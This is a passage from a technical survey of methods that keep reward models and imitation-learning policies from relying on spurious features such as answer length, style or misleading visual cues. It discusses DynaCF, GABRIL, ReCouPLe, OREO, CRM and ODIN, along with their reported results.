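Both policy results come from a single family of language models, and neither team reported the uncertainty in its results. RRM mainly trains the reward model to detect whether an answer is relevant. Two relevant answers can still differ in both style and accuracy, and the pairs RRM adds do little to separate the effect of style from that of accuracy.

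In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues use rewritten responses only to decide how much weight each original pair should have. Simple rules edit the preferred response, for example by changing its formatting or tone. During training, the program checks how much each edit changes that response's lead over the rejected one:

```
weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)
```

Sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if an edit reverses the choice. For the larger of two reward models, the weighting raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 49.8% to 54.4%, with almost no change on the easy part. But weights calculated before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.5%. Liu and colleagues explain that the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to discourage.

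Reweighting can't separate features that always occur together, as they do in the two-feature calculation. *DynaCF* relies on reweighting, so it needs data in which style and quality sometimes occur separately. Newly written pairs can supply such examples when the existing data lacks them. The main tests of *DynaCF* also did not include training a policy on the resulting reward models.

All these text methods assume that a person or model can identify which changes preserve quality. If an edit removes a useful detail, the reward model may learn to ignore that detail. An experimenter working with robots, by contrast, can check each new run against the true reward. Even so, the text results are more encouraging than the preliminary robot trial, in which the policy was still bad after 50 rounds of new comparisons. One reason may be that the text methods design pairs to separate style from content,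 while the robot trial added comparisons of whatever the latest policy did.

### Asking for the reason

A demonstrator's eyes may reveal what they are paying attention to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total and driving a simulated car for 71 minutes. They turned each gaze record into a map of the image, with the brightest areas where the person was looking at that moment and fainter ones for where they had just looked or were about to look. Training then added a second goal to behavioural cloning:

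```
loss = error in predicting the action + λ × mismatch between network activity and gaze map
```

The policy doesn't need gaze data once training is over.

In ordinary Atari games, the method improved scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0%. When the team drew the previous action on the screen as a misleading cue, it improved them by 27.1%, as we would expect if gaze helps the network ignore the cue. The best of the other methods that use gaze as an additional training goal improved scores by 12.8% with the cue present. In the driving simulator, the method's gain was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. In two Atari games, it still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the demonstrations included gaze.

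Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that misleading features don't affect where the expert looks, though they acknowledge that experts can get distracted. They also did not design their method for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information lies in the past. Gaze also doesn't show which property of an object someone is judging. Someone who looks at the large red box could be judging its size or its colour. Likewise, a reader's gaze could show which sentence they spent time on, but not whether they were checking its accuracy or enjoying its tone.

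A written reason can name the property. In the method of Hwang and colleagues, called ReCouPLe, each preference comes with a short explanation such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the explanation into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns each robot run into a vector φ. The method then splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

```
part along the reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ
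remainder             = φ − part along the reason
```

The reward adds a contribution from each part. Training makes the first contribution predict the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second contribution to be equal for both runs, so that colour can't explain the preference through that contribution.

The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours or backgrounds that had matched the right choice in training. The plain model trained on the same mixture of tasks. The last column gives results for the better of ReCouPLe's two versions.

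| Test | Plain reward model | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, two training tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Picking, four training tasks | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| Pulling, four training tasks | 0.907 | 0.867 |
| Picking from camera images, four training tasks | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Pushing, with misleading background colours | 0.367 | 0.793 |

Giving reasons with the comparisons usually helped, most of all with images. Accuracy on the first test was still 0.783 when only 25% of the pairs had reasons. Using 16 different wordings instead of one raised it to 0.867. Policies trained on the new rewards also generally succeeded more often.

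The gain probably came partly from the variety of training tasks, not only from the words. The network that represents the robot's runs starts with no link between "larger" and size, so in a single task it could learn to place redness along ψ instead. But the larger cube was red in some training tasks and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same, so size was the simplest property that fit the reason in every task. The plain model was trained on the same tasks and did worse, so the shared reason did help. However, these results don't show that it would be enough if the larger cube were red in every task.

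A language model has some understanding of "accurate" or "concise", so a reason might help it more. Naming the intended feature usually helped in the classifier experiments with Spanish code. Researchers have also tried related methods for text. Crome uses a language model's account of what should make an answer good, and some of the generative reward models that Lai and colleagues tested had been trained to give better reasons for their choices. In both cases, though, the reasons don't come from the person who made the choice.

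Reasons from real labellers would also be less reliable than those in the robot tests, which Hwang and colleagues generated automatically, either from a fixed rule or from the parts of the true reward that favoured the winning run. A labeller swayed by length might sincerely write that the answer was "more thorough", and training on that reason could strengthen the length bias. Asking for reasons should therefore carry over better as a remedy for distractors that labellers know are irrelevant than for influences they don't notice.

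### Making the score ignore a feature

A designer can also train a network so that a feature has little effect from the start. For games, a method called OREO identifies objects in the image and hides randomly chosen ones entirely during training, which discourages the policy from relying too much on any single object. In tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, it improved scores over plain cloning by 13.0% in ordinary games and 11.3% in those with the misleading cue. Designers can use OREO without knowing which object is misleading, but it is as likely to hide a useful object as a useless one.

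Hiding random words would not make a reward model ignore length or tone, because those are properties of the whole answer. Text methods therefore target a specific feature and penalize the reward model for depending on it. Lamparth and colleagues describe one such method, the causal reward model (CRM) of Wang and colleagues (2025; not the *WorldPM* team). Its penalty measures how much a distribution inside the reward model differs between groups of responses, such as short and long ones.

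Equal distributions are necessary for the score to ignore length, but they aren't sufficient. Suppose padding raises the scores of half the answers by 1 point and lowers the rest by 1 point. The overall distribution could stay the same even though every score depends on padding. In tests with film and business reviews, one version of CRM reduced the targeted bias and improved accuracy. Another version lowered accuracy on the film reviews by up to 21 percentage points, although Lamparth and colleagues note that this training run may have failed.

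ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model one output that learns to track answer length and another that learns to be uncorrelated with it. The designer discards the length output before training the policy. In the original tests, ODIN's policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same length. When Bu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to WebGPT, its policy gave shorter answers than the ordinary policy, winning 28% of comparisons between the two and losing 31%.

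Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. Their policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. This is a single training run, but the design has a clear advantage when some questions call for longer answers. However, it is not strictly invariant to length, so it again has to learn from the preference data when length is useful, and it can't if the labellers simply like long answers.
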